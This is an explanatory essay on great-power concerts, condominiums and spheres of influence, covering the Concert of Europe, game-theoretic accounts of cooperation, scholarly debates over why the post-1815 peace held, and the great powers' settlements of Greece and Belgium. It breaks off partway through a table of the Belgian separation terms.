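# Great-power concerts and condominiums in history and why they broke down

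## What it means for great powers to rule jointly

On 15 November 1831, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty with Belgium in London that fixed the borders of the new country, which had broken away from the Netherlands the year before. Belgium signed even though the five powers had refused its envoy's requests to change the frontier, the debt it was to take over and the rules for river traffic. According to the Belgian foreign minister's report to parliament, *Rapport fait à la Chambre des Représentants* (1831), the five answered that neither the substance nor the wording of their 24 articles could change, and they told the Dutch the same.

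Great powers have often agreed to manage a weaker country or a disputed region together instead of competing over it. Sometimes they decide in conference, sometimes they govern a territory jointly, and sometimes they only mark out areas where each leaves the other alone. A third party is a state, people or other actor that is subject to such an arrangement but has no vote in it. Belgium and the Netherlands were both third parties in 1831, when their envoys could plead in London but the five great powers made the decisions.

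### Great powers and the trouble with cooperation

A great power is a state that other strong states accept as having a say in matters beyond its own region or borders. Strength counts for a lot, but it is not enough without that acceptance. According to Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, Europeans did not formally distinguish great powers from other states before the nineteenth century. The victors over Napoleon did so in May 1814, when they agreed in a secret clause of their peace treaty with France that Europe's balance of power would follow principles "determined upon by the Allied Powers amongst themselves". Lascurettes connects their claim to this authority with mass conscription, which had recently allowed governments with large populations to raise armies that small states could not match.

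The great powers were far from equal. The historian Paul Schroeder, quoted in Humphreys's *Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics* (2017), counted Britain and Russia as superpowers and Prussia as a power "called great by courtesy only". That recognition was enough to give Prussia a seat in London. Attempts to replace recognition with measurement produce odd results. Lascurettes describes a study group he belonged to that scored candidates for a modern concert on eight indicators, including territory, population, military spending and contributions to peace operations. Ten qualified by ranking in the world's top fifteen on at least five of the eight. The list included the European Union, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, but did not include Britain and France separately, although both hold vetoes in the UN Security Council.

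Great powers have no government above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with long periods of calm. In 1831, for example, no court or police force could have compelled Russia to keep its promises to Britain.

Why this should obstruct states that want the same thing is less obvious. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains it with two simple games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Write C for cooperating and D for defecting, with a player's own move first. Each hunter then ranks the outcomes

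CC > DC > DD > CD.

Everyone prefers the stag. Yet a hunter who suspects that somebody else will run after a rabbit does better to run first, and if he voices the suspicion he gives the others a reason to suspect him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the top two outcomes change places:

DC > CC > DD > CD.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting even when he is sure that his partner will cooperate, so defection is the only rational choice in a single round. But if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each has something to lose from a breakdown, and cooperation becomes possible on much the same terms as in the Stag Hunt. Under joint rule, a power defects when it breaks an arrangement for its own gain while its partners still keep to it.

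Officials have reasoned this way. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three outcomes. If only Britain built a line, Britain would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage; if both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. He concluded that Britain should build. He did not list a fourth outcome, in which neither side built, though an agreement could have achieved it.

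Fear adds to the difficulty even when no state is greedy. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built up its fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right. The German fleet was indeed an instrument against them, but they overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

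Great powers get involved in weaker countries because states try to control, or at least neutralise, the land on their borders. A neighbouring power can see such a buffer as an advance. A joint arrangement can reduce this danger, since a power that trusts its rivals to leave a buffer alone has less reason to seize it first. But the arrangement has to survive under the same anarchy that made it useful. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner content today may want something different in ten years.

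The partners also do not need the arrangement equally. After 1815 Austria, with strong neighbours on all sides and restless subjects at home, wanted the powers to regulate most disputes jointly. Britain, an island with little to fear from revolutions abroad, preferred a looser arrangement. Jervis attributes the difference to vulnerability, since Austria could not safely wait, as Britain could, until an aggressor had shown its intentions.

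### The forms of joint rule

Forms of joint rule differ in what the powers share (decisions, a territory, or only a line between their separate zones) and in how many of them decide.

| Form | What the powers share | How many decide | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | Decisions | Two or more, usually several | Rival great powers make a standing practice of consulting, restraining themselves and settling disputes together, without giving up competition |
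| Directorate | Decisions | A small group | A few powers claim the right to decide for a larger body of states |
| Two-power condominium | Decisions | Two | The two leading powers jointly manage matters that affect everyone else |
| Territorial condominium | A territory | Two or more | States hold sovereignty or governing authority over one territory jointly |
| Joint occupation | A territory, with lines drawn inside it | Several | Victors govern a defeated country through a common body and separate zones |
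| Spheres of influence | Only a line | Two or more | Each power accepts that another's wishes prevail in a given area |

What the partners share largely determines what they quarrel about. Powers that share decisions argue over which crises belong on the agenda. Joint owners of a territory have to keep agreeing on policemen, judges and budgets. Powers with separate spheres of influence have much less daily friction, but each has to guess how much activity across the dividing line the other will tolerate. The number of partners also matters, because a pair has no third member to mediate disputes.

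Real arrangements mix these forms. The Concert of Europe, which Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and later France maintained after 1815, contained spheres of influence. According to Charles Kupchan, whom Lascurettes cites, the other members tended to defer to Britain in the Low Countries and the Iberian peninsula, to Austria in northern Italy, and to Russia in parts of eastern Europe and the Ottoman lands. The permanent five of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are harder to classify, because their vetoes give them the legal standing of a directorate but they behave as a concert only when they agree.

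"Condominium" appears in the table with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In international law, a condominium is a territory over which two or more sovereigns have formally agreed to exercise equal rights together, without dividing it into national zones. Lawyers have long accepted that such an arrangement is possible, but states have seldom used it, mainly because it cannot be sustained once the sovereigns stop cooperating.

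In its political sense, "condominium" describes two leading powers running the world's affairs between them, usually while denying it. This sense requires no treaty or particular territory, and it became more common during the Cold War. *Super Powers and World Order* (1971), edited by Carsten Holbraad, started from the premise that something like limited cooperation had replaced the Cold War. Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, refers readers to Holbraad's own chapter in that volume, "Condominium and Concert", for an analysis of both terms.

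### Alliances, collective security and the rule of one

An alliance is directed against an adversary, while the members of a concert try to reach understandings that every great power can accept, including the one they might otherwise have allied against. An alliance can become a concert, as the coalition of 1814 did. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia had come together to defeat France, and in 1818 they admitted France to their meetings and widened their agenda from the threat of France to European security in general.

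Collective security is a promise by all members of a system to act against any aggressor, whoever the victim is. Under joint rule, the great powers decide whether to act. The Concert of Europe had no robust guarantee of collective security and no permanent staff, and Lascurettes reports that some scholars credit its success to this looseness, which left the powers free to adapt. Woodrow Wilson wanted the League of Nations to be the Concert's opposite. After the League failed, Franklin Roosevelt returned to the Concert as a guide for the Security Council. The UN combines collective security with joint rule by banning aggression in general but giving five states a veto over enforcement.

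Joint rule also differs from dominance by a single power, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Humphreys's definition of a concert requires at least two great powers that recognise each other's status. Some scholars, notably John Ikenberry, hold that British hegemony shaped the order after 1815. Humphreys accepts that if Britain dominated that order as the United States dominated the Western camp in the Cold War, the order was not a concert by his definition.

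In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull distinguished three grades of rule by a single great power. A power exercising "dominance" habitually uses force against lesser states and disregards their sovereignty. One exercising "primacy" leads without force or threats, as the United States did in NATO. "Hegemony" lies between the two, with the great power using force occasionally and reluctantly. These grades are also relevant to arrangements that were joint on paper. Britain and Egypt, for example, shared legal title to Sudan after 1899, but Britain did most of the ruling.

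Powers that rule jointly can also still go to war with each other. Humphreys uses this to distinguish concerts from security communities, whose member states no longer consider fighting one another. A concert makes war between its members less likely, but they still prepare for it.

### Four ways of ending

Joint arrangements have ended in four ways, and "breakdown" covers all of them.

Powers that rule jointly may go to war with each other. Austria and Prussia took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 and fought each other in 1866.

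Great powers that rule a territory jointly may later divide it, as Germany and the United States did with Samoa in 1899, when Britain gave up its share in return for gains elsewhere.

Joint rule can also end more quietly, when the partners stop using the arrangement or one of them leaves. The Soviet Union, for example, left the four-power council for Germany in 1948.

Finally, the partners may transfer authority to the people they govern, as the four occupiers of Austria did in 1955 and Britain and France did in the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, in 1980.

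"Breakdown" is an awkward word for a transfer, which may be what the third party wanted. How an arrangement ended is also, by itself, poor evidence of how well it worked, because one that served its members well for decades can end in a war and one that served them badly can end in an orderly handover.

Historians disagree about when the Concert of Europe ended. Some think it lasted until the eve of the First World War, and the 26 congresses and conferences that Lascurettes lists between 1814 and 1913 seem to support them. Others think it was finished by the early 1820s, when its members fell out over how to treat revolutions. Lascurettes himself puts the end in the middle of the century. He argues that the revolutions of 1848 did the decisive damage by bringing in leaders who had little experience of the system and more need to please their publics, and he sees the Crimean War of 1853–1856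 as more a symptom than a cause. On this view, meetings went on for another half-century, but the powers were no longer committed to settling Europe's territorial questions together, which had been the Concert's central commitment. Humphreys finds broad agreement among scholars only on the years from 1815 to 1848.

### Timeline, 1814–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1814–1815 | Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia claim the right to settle Europe's affairs and agree to hold periodic meetings |
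| 1818 | France joins them at Aix-la-Chapelle |
| 1820 | Austria, Prussia and Russia claim a right to act against revolutions; Britain objects |
| 1830–1832 | The five powers settle the separation of Belgium from the Netherlands; the Dutch accept only in 1839 |
| 1853–1856 | Britain and France fight Russia in the Crimean War |
| 1864–1866 | Austria and Prussia hold Schleswig and Holstein jointly, then go to war |
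| 1884–1885 | Powers meeting in Berlin agree rules for claiming African territory |
| 1889–1899 | Germany, Britain and the United States supervise Samoa together until its partition |
| 1899–1956 | Britain and Egypt hold Sudan as a condominium |
| 1906–1980 | Britain and France govern the New Hebrides jointly |
| 1912–1913 | The great powers confer in London on the Balkan War; most of them are at war with each other by August 1914 |
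| 1923–1956 | Foreign powers administer Tangier as an international zone |
| 1933 | Britain, France, Germany and Italy sign a Four-Power Pact that never takes effect |
| 1944–1945 | Churchill and Stalin divide influence in south-eastern Europe by percentages; Roosevelt joins them at Yalta |
| 1945 | Four powers occupy Germany and Austria; the UN Charter gives five states a veto |
| 1948 | The Soviet Union walks out of the control council for Germany |
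| 1955 | The four powers end the occupation of Austria |
| 1972–1973 | American and Soviet leaders sign agreements on restraint and nuclear war, and others suspect a condominium |
| 1990–1991 | The Security Council authorises force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait |
| 2000s | American writers propose a "G2", in which the United States and China would lead as a pair |
| 2011 | The Security Council authorises force in Libya, and the permanent five fall out over how NATO uses it |
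| 2025–2026 | Donald Trump revives the "G2" label, and American and Chinese leaders continue to meet |

The question is relevant again because an American president has begun using the label "G2" while the United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence, a technology whose effects neither can keep within its borders. Rules the two countries agreed between themselves would in practice affect many countries that had no vote on them.

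## When concerts form

The four powers that defeated Napoleon went on managing Europe's disputes together for a generation, although victorious coalitions usually break up. Explaining why this one lasted, and judging whether other rivals could do the same, requires a definition of a concert that isn't specific to Europe after 1815.

### What counts as a concert

Humphreys defines a concert as an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified model that no real case matches exactly. He starts from the reason people study concerts at all, which is an interest in making war between great powers rarer and less destructive. He then works out what an arrangement with that purpose must contain. His ideal concert is:

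- an institution that creates order, meaning a set of rules and procedures on which the members base their expectations of each other;
- operating under anarchy;
- centred on great powers that recognise each other as such;
- intended to make war among them less frequent and less severe;
- by accommodating competing interests;
- without ruling out competition.

Humphreys does not prescribe how a concert should conduct its diplomacy. The powers may hold summits or rely on ambassadors, as long as they talk often enough to reach common understandings and their diplomats have some freedom from domestic pressure. Each government must also be able to rank its interests, because it won't make concessions if it considers all of them vital.

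Scholars have called several later episodes concerts, and they fit this definition to different degrees. Two of them had more of the form of a concert than the substance. In 1919–20 the victors of the First World War wanted to prevent another one, but the United States and Russia were soon outside the coalition, and the remaining powers did little to accommodate Germany. In 1945–46 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain accepted each other's rank and set up common bodies, but they could not reconcile their main interests.

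Détente, the easing of Soviet–American relations around 1969–74, fits the definition of a concert fairly well. Humphreys requires only two powers, and both governments wanted to avoid nuclear war while continuing to compete. Détente falls short mainly on accommodation, since the two found it easier to agree about weapons than about their conflicts in other countries. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, fits less well. Humphreys calls it a club because he restricts concerts to security. Its members are also allies who no longer consider fighting one another, so they have no war among themselves to prevent.

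Jervis argues in *From Balance to Concert* that concerts arise only after a great war against a "potential hegemon", a state that might come to dominate the rest. Humphreys objects that if this is part of the definition, nobody could build a concert to prevent such a war. He is right about the definition, but Jervis is also making a claim about causes, which can be compared with the historical record.

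### The Vienna settlement

The Concert of Europe, the model case, took shape in a series of treaties. At Chaumont in March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised not to make a separate peace with France and to remain allies for at least twenty years, an unprecedented length. The Congress of Vienna met that September. Its Final Act of June 1815 gathered many separate territorial agreements into one treaty, so that a change to any of them concerned all the signatories.

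On 20 November 1815, after Napoleon's return and defeat at Waterloo, the four powers renewed their pact as the Quadruple Alliance. They also agreed to "renew their Meetings at fixed periods" to consult on their common interests and the peace of Europe. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, calls the result the first forum in history in which several powers met in peacetime to manage crises.

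Another rule, which Lascurettes considers the core of the system, barred any power from changing Europe's borders without the consent of the others, or at least without consulting them. The powers left enforcement vague. According to a British memorandum of 1818, quoted by Slantchev (2005) in *Territory and Commitment*, any state could resent a breach of the treaties, alone or with others, but none had a positive obligation to act.

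The victors treated France leniently. It kept roughly its 1790 borders, and although it had to pay an indemnity of 700 million francs and support an occupying army, the allies withdrew the army ahead of schedule. When France joined their meetings at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, the original four also renewed their alliance against it and told the French government so in confidence.

The victors had come close to fighting each other before they settled any of this. In late 1814 Tsar Alexander I of Russia claimed most of Poland, where he had 200,000 troops, and supported Prussia's claim to the whole of Saxony. On 30 December the Prussian chief minister, Karl August von Hardenberg, said that a refusal to recognise the annexation would amount to a declaration of war. Four days later Austria, Britain and France signed a secret defensive alliance. Alexander kept most of what he wanted in Poland but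 stopped backing Prussia, which had to settle for about two-fifths of Saxony.

### Why Jervis thinks a great war comes first

Jervis begins with the balance of power, under which states are restrained mainly by the opposition they expect from others. This system requires states to be free to change allies as their interests change and to regard war as a normal instrument of policy. A long war against a would-be dominant state weakens both conditions. The victors have fought side by side and see the loser as unusually dangerous, so they are slower to take its side against each other. They have also just learned how destructive a general war is. After 1815, many rulers also believed that war and revolution caused each other.

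After the war, the victors have more reason to cooperate. Quarrels among them become more dangerous, because the defeated enemy could exploit them and the victors might have to fight the same war again. They can contain that enemy only together, so each has a reason to want the others strong. They also have less to gain from defecting, because they have just written the peace terms and are fairly content with them. If the system has more than two major powers, one that cooperates while a partner cheats can expect some help from the others.

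Jervis adds that partners in a concert can see more of what the others are doing. After 1815 governments often announced their plans even when they expected objections. They negotiated jointly with outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire, which made it harder for any one government to strike a private bargain. They also put self-denying clauses in their treaties, promising to seek no territory or exclusive advantage from a joint action. Each government also knew that its partners had the same reasons to cooperate.

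Jervis counts only three concerts. The first lasted from 1815 to 1854 and was strongest until 1822. The other two were brief attempts after the world wars, which he admits may not deserve the name. After 1918 Britain offered to guarantee France's security only if the United States joined. When the Americans stayed out, France turned to harsh measures of its own against Germany. After 1945 the division of Germany removed the common danger. The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, anticipated this in May 1946, when he called a single Germany "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together".

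### The Prisoner's Dilemma with numbers

Jervis explains in words how repetition and different payoffs can make cooperation rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A standard result in game theory gives the exact condition. Suppose that each round is worth the following to a power:

- T = 5 if it defects while its partner cooperates (the temptation);
- R = 3 if both cooperate (the reward);
- P = 1 if both defect (the punishment);
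- S = −4 if it cooperates while its partner defects (the sucker's payoff).

Suppose also that both powers cooperate until one defects, and that neither ever cooperates again after that. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a power gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if leaders are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon. Permanent cooperation is worth

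R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

A power that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + wP/(1 − w).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If conflict becomes more damaging and P falls to −3, the threshold drops to 2/8 = 0.25. A government then has enough reason to cooperate even if it cares only a quarter as much about the next round as about this one.

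The other changes that Jervis describes also move the threshold:

| Change after a great war | Values | Lowest w at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 0.50 |
| Conflict costs more | P = −3 | 0.25 |
| Unity brings more | R = 4 | 0.25 |
| Defection gains less | T = 4 | 0.33 |

Transparency matters because cheating benefits a power for longer when nobody notices it. If a power can collect T for two rounds before its partner reacts, w² rather than w has to reach 0.5, so the threshold for w rises from 0.50 to about 0.71.

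S does not appear in the formula because the formula assumes that each power is sure the other will start by cooperating. If a power is unsure, S matters. For example, with the starting values and w = 0.8, a power might face a partner that will either follow the same rule or always defect. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 45 per cent. The threshold falls to 25 per cent if other powers would help the victim, raising S from −4 to −1.

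These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the governments of 1815. The formula also shows only when cooperation can last. Two powers that each expect the other to defect will both defect, however much they care about the future.

### Three rival explanations

A great war against a would-be dominant state does not always produce a concert. Slantchev's counterexample is the Utrecht settlement of 1713, made after a coalition stopped Louis XIV of France. Those victors also readmitted France quickly, formed a Quadruple Alliance and held conferences. Yet between 1715 and 1814 European states fought 34 wars, 23 of them over territory, and great powers fought each other 20 times. During the Concert, by the same count, there were 13 wars, and great powers fought each other only in the Crimea.

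Slantchev attributes the difference to the territorial settlement. Napoleon had eliminated most of the small states of central Europe, which gave the victors an unusual chance to redraw its borders. More than 350 German states existed before his conquests, and the settlement restored only 38. Russia and Britain, the strongest powers, got most of what they wanted and had little reason to disturb the result. France and Prussia might have gained from changing it, but each faced neighbours with a motive and the strength to resist. Around France, for example, the victors placed an enlarged Netherlands, Prussian territory on the Rhine, a neutral Switzerland and a stronger Sardinia, with Austria behind it in Italy.

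Slantchev calls this bargain self-enforcing. Any serious change to the settlement would hurt some group of powers strong enough to stop it, so no government had to defend it out of duty. Governments were as ambitious as those of the eighteenth century, but they behaved differently because they faced different risks.

He also specifies what would count against his argument, such as a Russian attempt to overturn the settlement or a French attempt that nobody opposed. He finds that France and Prussia tested the limits and then retreated. In 1840 France supported Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers signed an agreement without it. France mobilised close to half a million soldiers. Then King Louis-Philippe forced out his combative chief minister, Adolphe Thiers, and tacitly accepted the four powers' terms. In 1850 Prussia gave up a plan for a German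 union under its own leadership after Austria mobilised and sent an ultimatum.

Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, agrees that exhaustion cannot explain the peace, since earlier wars had left Europe about as tired and as afraid of revolution. He attributes the peace to lasting changes in the system. The powers guaranteed each other's security and status, kept colonial quarrels out of European politics and placed buffer states between themselves.

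Schroeder's best evidence is the revolutions of 1848–1850. They discredited the conservative politics of 1815 across much of the continent, yet no two great powers went to war, no international border moved and no treaty was torn up. Schroeder also compares battle deaths, estimating 1,858,000 for 1715–1792 and 635,000 for 1815–1914. Adjusted for period length and population growth, the earlier rate was seven to eight times higher. The figures are rough and leave out the wars of 1792–1815, but even a large error would not remove the gap.

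Schroeder later went further, tracing the powers' restraint to a "mutual consensus on norms and rules, respect for law", in a passage that Slantchev quotes. The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen likewise thinks that the leaders intended to manage Europe together. In a passage quoted by Lascurettes, she argues that they added the promise of consultation in November 1815 because they doubted that the new borders would keep the peace. Slantchev replies that Schroeder infers new norms from peaceful behaviour and then uses them to explain that behaviour. He also doubts that governments' values had changed, because they returned to war so easily after the Crimean War.

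The political scientist Korina Kagan doubts that the Concert of Europe amounted to much. In *The Myth of the European Concert* (1998), she examined the crises over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and found a great deal of ordinary power politics. Many scholars had treated the Concert as the leading example of an effective security institution, and Kagan concluded that "these findings deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area" (quoted in Lindley).

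### Evidence that separates them

Peace alone cannot settle the dispute, because every side can explain the peace. The best tests are cases in which a power could have made gains by force and expected no one to stop it. Private papers are especially useful because a government has good reason to advertise its restraint in public.

Rendall (2006), in *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, looked for cases of restraint in Russian documents. In 1829 a Russian army was approaching Constantinople after defeating the Ottomans. The foreign minister, Karl Nesselrode, told the commanding general that the British and French ministers there could do "very little harm", but Russia still halted its advance. The official Dmitrii Dashkov argued in an internal memorandum that Russia needed secure borders and influence more than new land, and could get them more easily if the Ottoman Empire survived.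 Nesselrode also feared that other powers, even if weak for the moment, would eventually combine against Russia and bring about a general war.

Fear of the other powers was more immediate in 1833, when Russian troops landed on the Bosphorus to protect the sultan from Mehemet Ali. General Paskevich, a confidant of Tsar Nicholas I, warned that if Russia acted alone it would have "all Europe as enemies". The Russians made a point of consulting Austria before and during the operation.

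These papers fit Slantchev's account of a satisfied Russia well. They give less support to the argument about norms, because the officials reasoned mostly about Russia's own advantage. The main exception is Alexander I. When he held back from war with the Ottomans in 1821, he valued unity among the powers and opposed revolution at least as much as he feared resistance. But one tsar's convictions are weak evidence that outlooks changed across Europe.

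Kagan is right that the powers pursued their interests, but her conclusion is too broad. The Vienna settlement did not cover the Ottoman Empire, so the crises she studies come from the region where we would expect the Concert to be weakest. Even there, Russia passed up gains it thought it could make.

Lindley found that meeting together modestly improved what governments knew about each other in four of the five early crises he studied, mainly by making threats and divisions clearer. He compared these crises with the first partition of Poland in 1772, which Austria, Prussia and Russia arranged through bilateral talks over about three years. With only bilateral talks, five powers need ten meetings for each to meet every other once. Lindley's best example is the secret alliance of 3 January 1815, because the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, let Tsar Alexander guess its existence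 the next day. Rendall's evidence weakens this example, because the tsar had signalled before the treaty was signed that he wanted a compromise.

Jervis therefore seems right that the meetings helped, though much of what the powers learned there was how far their partners would go to stop them. The territorial bargain probably did more to keep the peace. It also depended on a great war, but for a different reason from the one Jervis emphasises. The war had undone the old borders and shown how strong each power was.

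### Whether a concert can form without a great war

Every concert on Jervis's list followed a great war, but three cases, two of which barely lasted, are too few to show that concerts cannot form in other ways. In the repeated game, anything that makes conflict damaging enough can have the same effect as a great war. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate, but Jervis argues that they helped make a concert unnecessary after 1945, because each superpower could protect its core interests with its own threats. Fear of war favours a concert only when the powers doubt that they can stay safe separately.

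*The New Concert of Powers*, a 2021 essay by Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, is the best-known recent proposal for a concert. It suggests six members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. They would keep senior representatives at a permanent headquarters to consult with one another, while existing bodies such as the United Nations would still make formal decisions. Democratic and non-democratic members would have equal standing. Four regional organisations, including the African Union, would have delegations at the headquarters without being members.

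Scholars led by Harald Müller and Carsten Rauch considered a similar idea in a 2017 book, *Great Power Multilateralism and War Prevention*. Humphreys's ideal type comes from that book. He uses it to suggest that a new concert would have the best chance if other states accepted its membership as legitimate, its members widely feared a great-power war, and it faced little competition from other institutions. He thinks personal trust between leaders would also help, but he is less sure about the effects of trade between the members, pressure from their publics or the number of seats.

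Some of these conditions are hard to meet today. Humphreys notes that the growth of international institutions has changed the anarchy in which the old Concert worked. Many governments also now accept that a state can forfeit some of its sovereign rights by mistreating its people. Nineteenth-century diplomats could separate security from self-determination and human rights, but Humphreys doubts that today's diplomats could or should. States left out of a new concert would also have reason to object, since they have a vote in the UN General Assembly and would have none in the concert.

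The rule against unilateral territorial change is another obstacle. In February 2022, less than a year after Haass and Kupchan's essay appeared, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The members of 1815 had agreed on a map before they promised to meet regularly, and they had just fought a war that showed what each could demand. The six would have to settle their claims without either advantage, though a supporter could argue that wars like the one in Ukraine are why the powers need a place to consult.

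## How the Concert of Europe settled the affairs of small states

The great powers agreed in 1815 to consult one another before changing Europe's borders. They made a more limited promise to smaller states in a protocol signed at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, undertaking to meet about another state's affairs only at its invitation and to let it take part. In practice, they usually settled the terms among themselves and then presented them. Lascurettes quotes the historian Richard Elrod's observation that the powers never invited a lesser state to their meetings if it was the enemy of one of them.

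### Greece, 1826–1832

The Greeks had been in revolt against the Ottoman Empire since 1821. In April 1826, while an Egyptian army was reconquering the Peloponnese for the sultan, Britain and Russia agreed that Greece should become a self-governing dependency that paid the sultan an annual tribute. France joined them in the Treaty of London of 6 July 1827. According to the treaty text in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *Protocol relative to the Affairs of Greece*), the Greeks had asked Britain and France to mediate, but only the three powers signed the treaty.

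In Article 5, the powers promised each other not to seek "any augmentation of territory, any exclusive influence" or any trading advantage that other nations could not equally obtain. The promise was meant to assure each power that its partners would not exploit the intervention, and it gave the Greeks no say in the terms. Because it applied only to the Greek settlement, Russia did not formally break it by going to war with the Ottomans separately in 1828 and taking the mouths of the Danube and a stretch of the Black Sea coast in the peace of 1829.

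An additional article gave the sultan one month to accept mediation. If he refused, the powers would open relations with the Greeks. If the fighting continued, they would keep the two sides apart "without, however, taking any part in the hostilities". If the Greeks rejected the terms, the powers would continue the pacification anyway.

The Greeks accepted an armistice, but the sultan refused. On 20 October 1827 British, French and Russian squadrons entered the bay of Navarino, where the Ottoman and Egyptian fleets lay at anchor, to press for a ceasefire. Shooting broke out, and within hours the allies had destroyed most of the Ottoman and Egyptian ships. The British government called the battle an "untoward event", but it left the sultan with little chance of reconquering Greece.

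Between 1828 and 1832 the powers drew the Greek border four times. Their protocol of November 1828 included only the Peloponnese and the Cyclades, according to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, a Greek cultural institution. In March 1829 they moved the line north, between the gulfs near Arta and Volos. In February 1830 they recognised Greece as fully independent but moved the border south. In 1832 they returned to the Arta–Volos line and rejected requests from the people of Crete and Samos to join the new state.

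The Greek government learned of these decisions afterwards. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Treaties and Protocols* records that in 1829 a British representative sent Governor Ioannis Kapodistrias a copy of the latest protocol and explained it to him. In July 1832 the three powers signed a border treaty with the Ottomans and then passed the relevant articles to the Greek foreign minister in confidence.

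The powers also chose Greece's king. Their first candidate, Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, withdrew in May 1830 after failing to get a better frontier. They then turned to Otto, the seventeen-year-old second son of the king of Bavaria. The parties to the convention of 7 May 1832 were Britain, France and Russia on one side and Bavaria on the other, according to the official title in the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Convention relative to the sovereignty of Greece*. Otto's father signed for him because he was a minor, and a Greek national assembly confirmed the choice three months later, according to Archontology's *Greece*. A sceptical peer remarked that Earl Grey, the British prime minister, "had a great fancy for making kings". Hansard's *Greek Loan Act* records a speaker in Parliament arguing that the powers had used "authority delegated to them by the Greek nation".

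The king came with a loan of 60 million francs. Each power guaranteed a third of it, and Greece had to put its first revenues towards the repayments. Much of the money did not stay in Greece. The powers had awarded the Ottomans an indemnity for Greece's better border, which took about 12.5 million out of 31.7 million, according to an 1860 account of the loan in the Encyclopaedia Britannica. According to the same account, Russia was the real beneficiary, because the Ottomans owed it money. Moving Bavarian troops to Greece and back took another 4.7 million, and about a third was left after some smaller items. In 1871 the British chancellor told the Commons that Greece had never repaid the loan, so the guarantors had to.

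The three partners remained wary of each other throughout. In 1830 they had agreed that no foreign troops could enter Greece unless all three consented. French soldiers were still there in August 1832, and in a debate recorded in Hansard, the Duke of Wellington said he suspected France of planning a separate deal about the troops with the new king, Otto. Grey assured him that the French would leave once Otto's Bavarian troops arrived.

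The Greeks were more successful at changing the settlement from inside. Russia, France and Otto's father had opposed a constitution. A revolt in Athens forced Otto to grant one in 1843–44, and another drove him from the throne in 1862.

### Belgium, 1830–1839

Diplomats from Britain, France and Russia were already meeting in London about Greece when the Belgians rebelled against King William I of the Netherlands in August 1830. The three powers brought in Austria and Prussia and extended the conference to Belgium. The powers had united Belgium with the Netherlands in 1815 as a barrier against France, and they now had to find another barrier without starting a war. William expected to take part as an equal, but according to *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* (2025), he got only limited opportunities to participate.

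In December 1830 the conference accepted that the two countries would separate. The tsar would have preferred to restore William, but the Poles had rebelled against Russia a few weeks earlier and his army was busy.

On 20 January 1831 the five powers set out Belgium's borders, declared it perpetually neutral, and promised again, in almost the same words as in 1827, to seek no gains for themselves. *The Neutrality of Belgium* (Fuehr, 1915) quotes their protocol at length; the book is a German defence of the invasion of 1914 and is useful mainly for its documents. The promise was aimed at France, whose envoy, Talleyrand, spent two days arguing for pieces of Belgian frontier. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, was determined that France should not get "even a cabbage garden or a vineyard". France put off its formal acceptance until April.

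Belgium's neutrality suited its neighbours, but many Belgians saw it as interference. According to a Russian envoy, Palmerston considered the Belgians a restless people and thought it necessary to "condemn" them to a peaceful existence.

Belgium also was not entirely free to choose its king. Its congress elected a son of the French king in February 1831, but Palmerston made clear that acceptance would mean war, and the French king declined on his son's behalf. In June the Belgians elected Leopold, who had turned down the Greek throne. He would accept the Belgian throne only if they accepted the conference's terms.

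Those terms changed three times after January:

| Text | Territory | Belgium's share of the debt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases of Separation, January 1831 | The Netherlands keeps its 1790 borders, and William keeps Luxembourg | 16/31 of the total | William accepts; Belgium refuses |
| Eighteen Articles, June 1831 | Much of the dispute over Luxembourg and Limburg stays open | Easier terms for Belgium | Belgium accepts; William refuses |
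| Twenty-Four Articles, October 1831 | Belgium loses half of Limburg and German-speaking Luxembourg | 8.4 million florins a year | Belgium accepts; William refuses |
| Final treaty, April 1839 | As in October 1831 | 5 million florins a year | Both sign |

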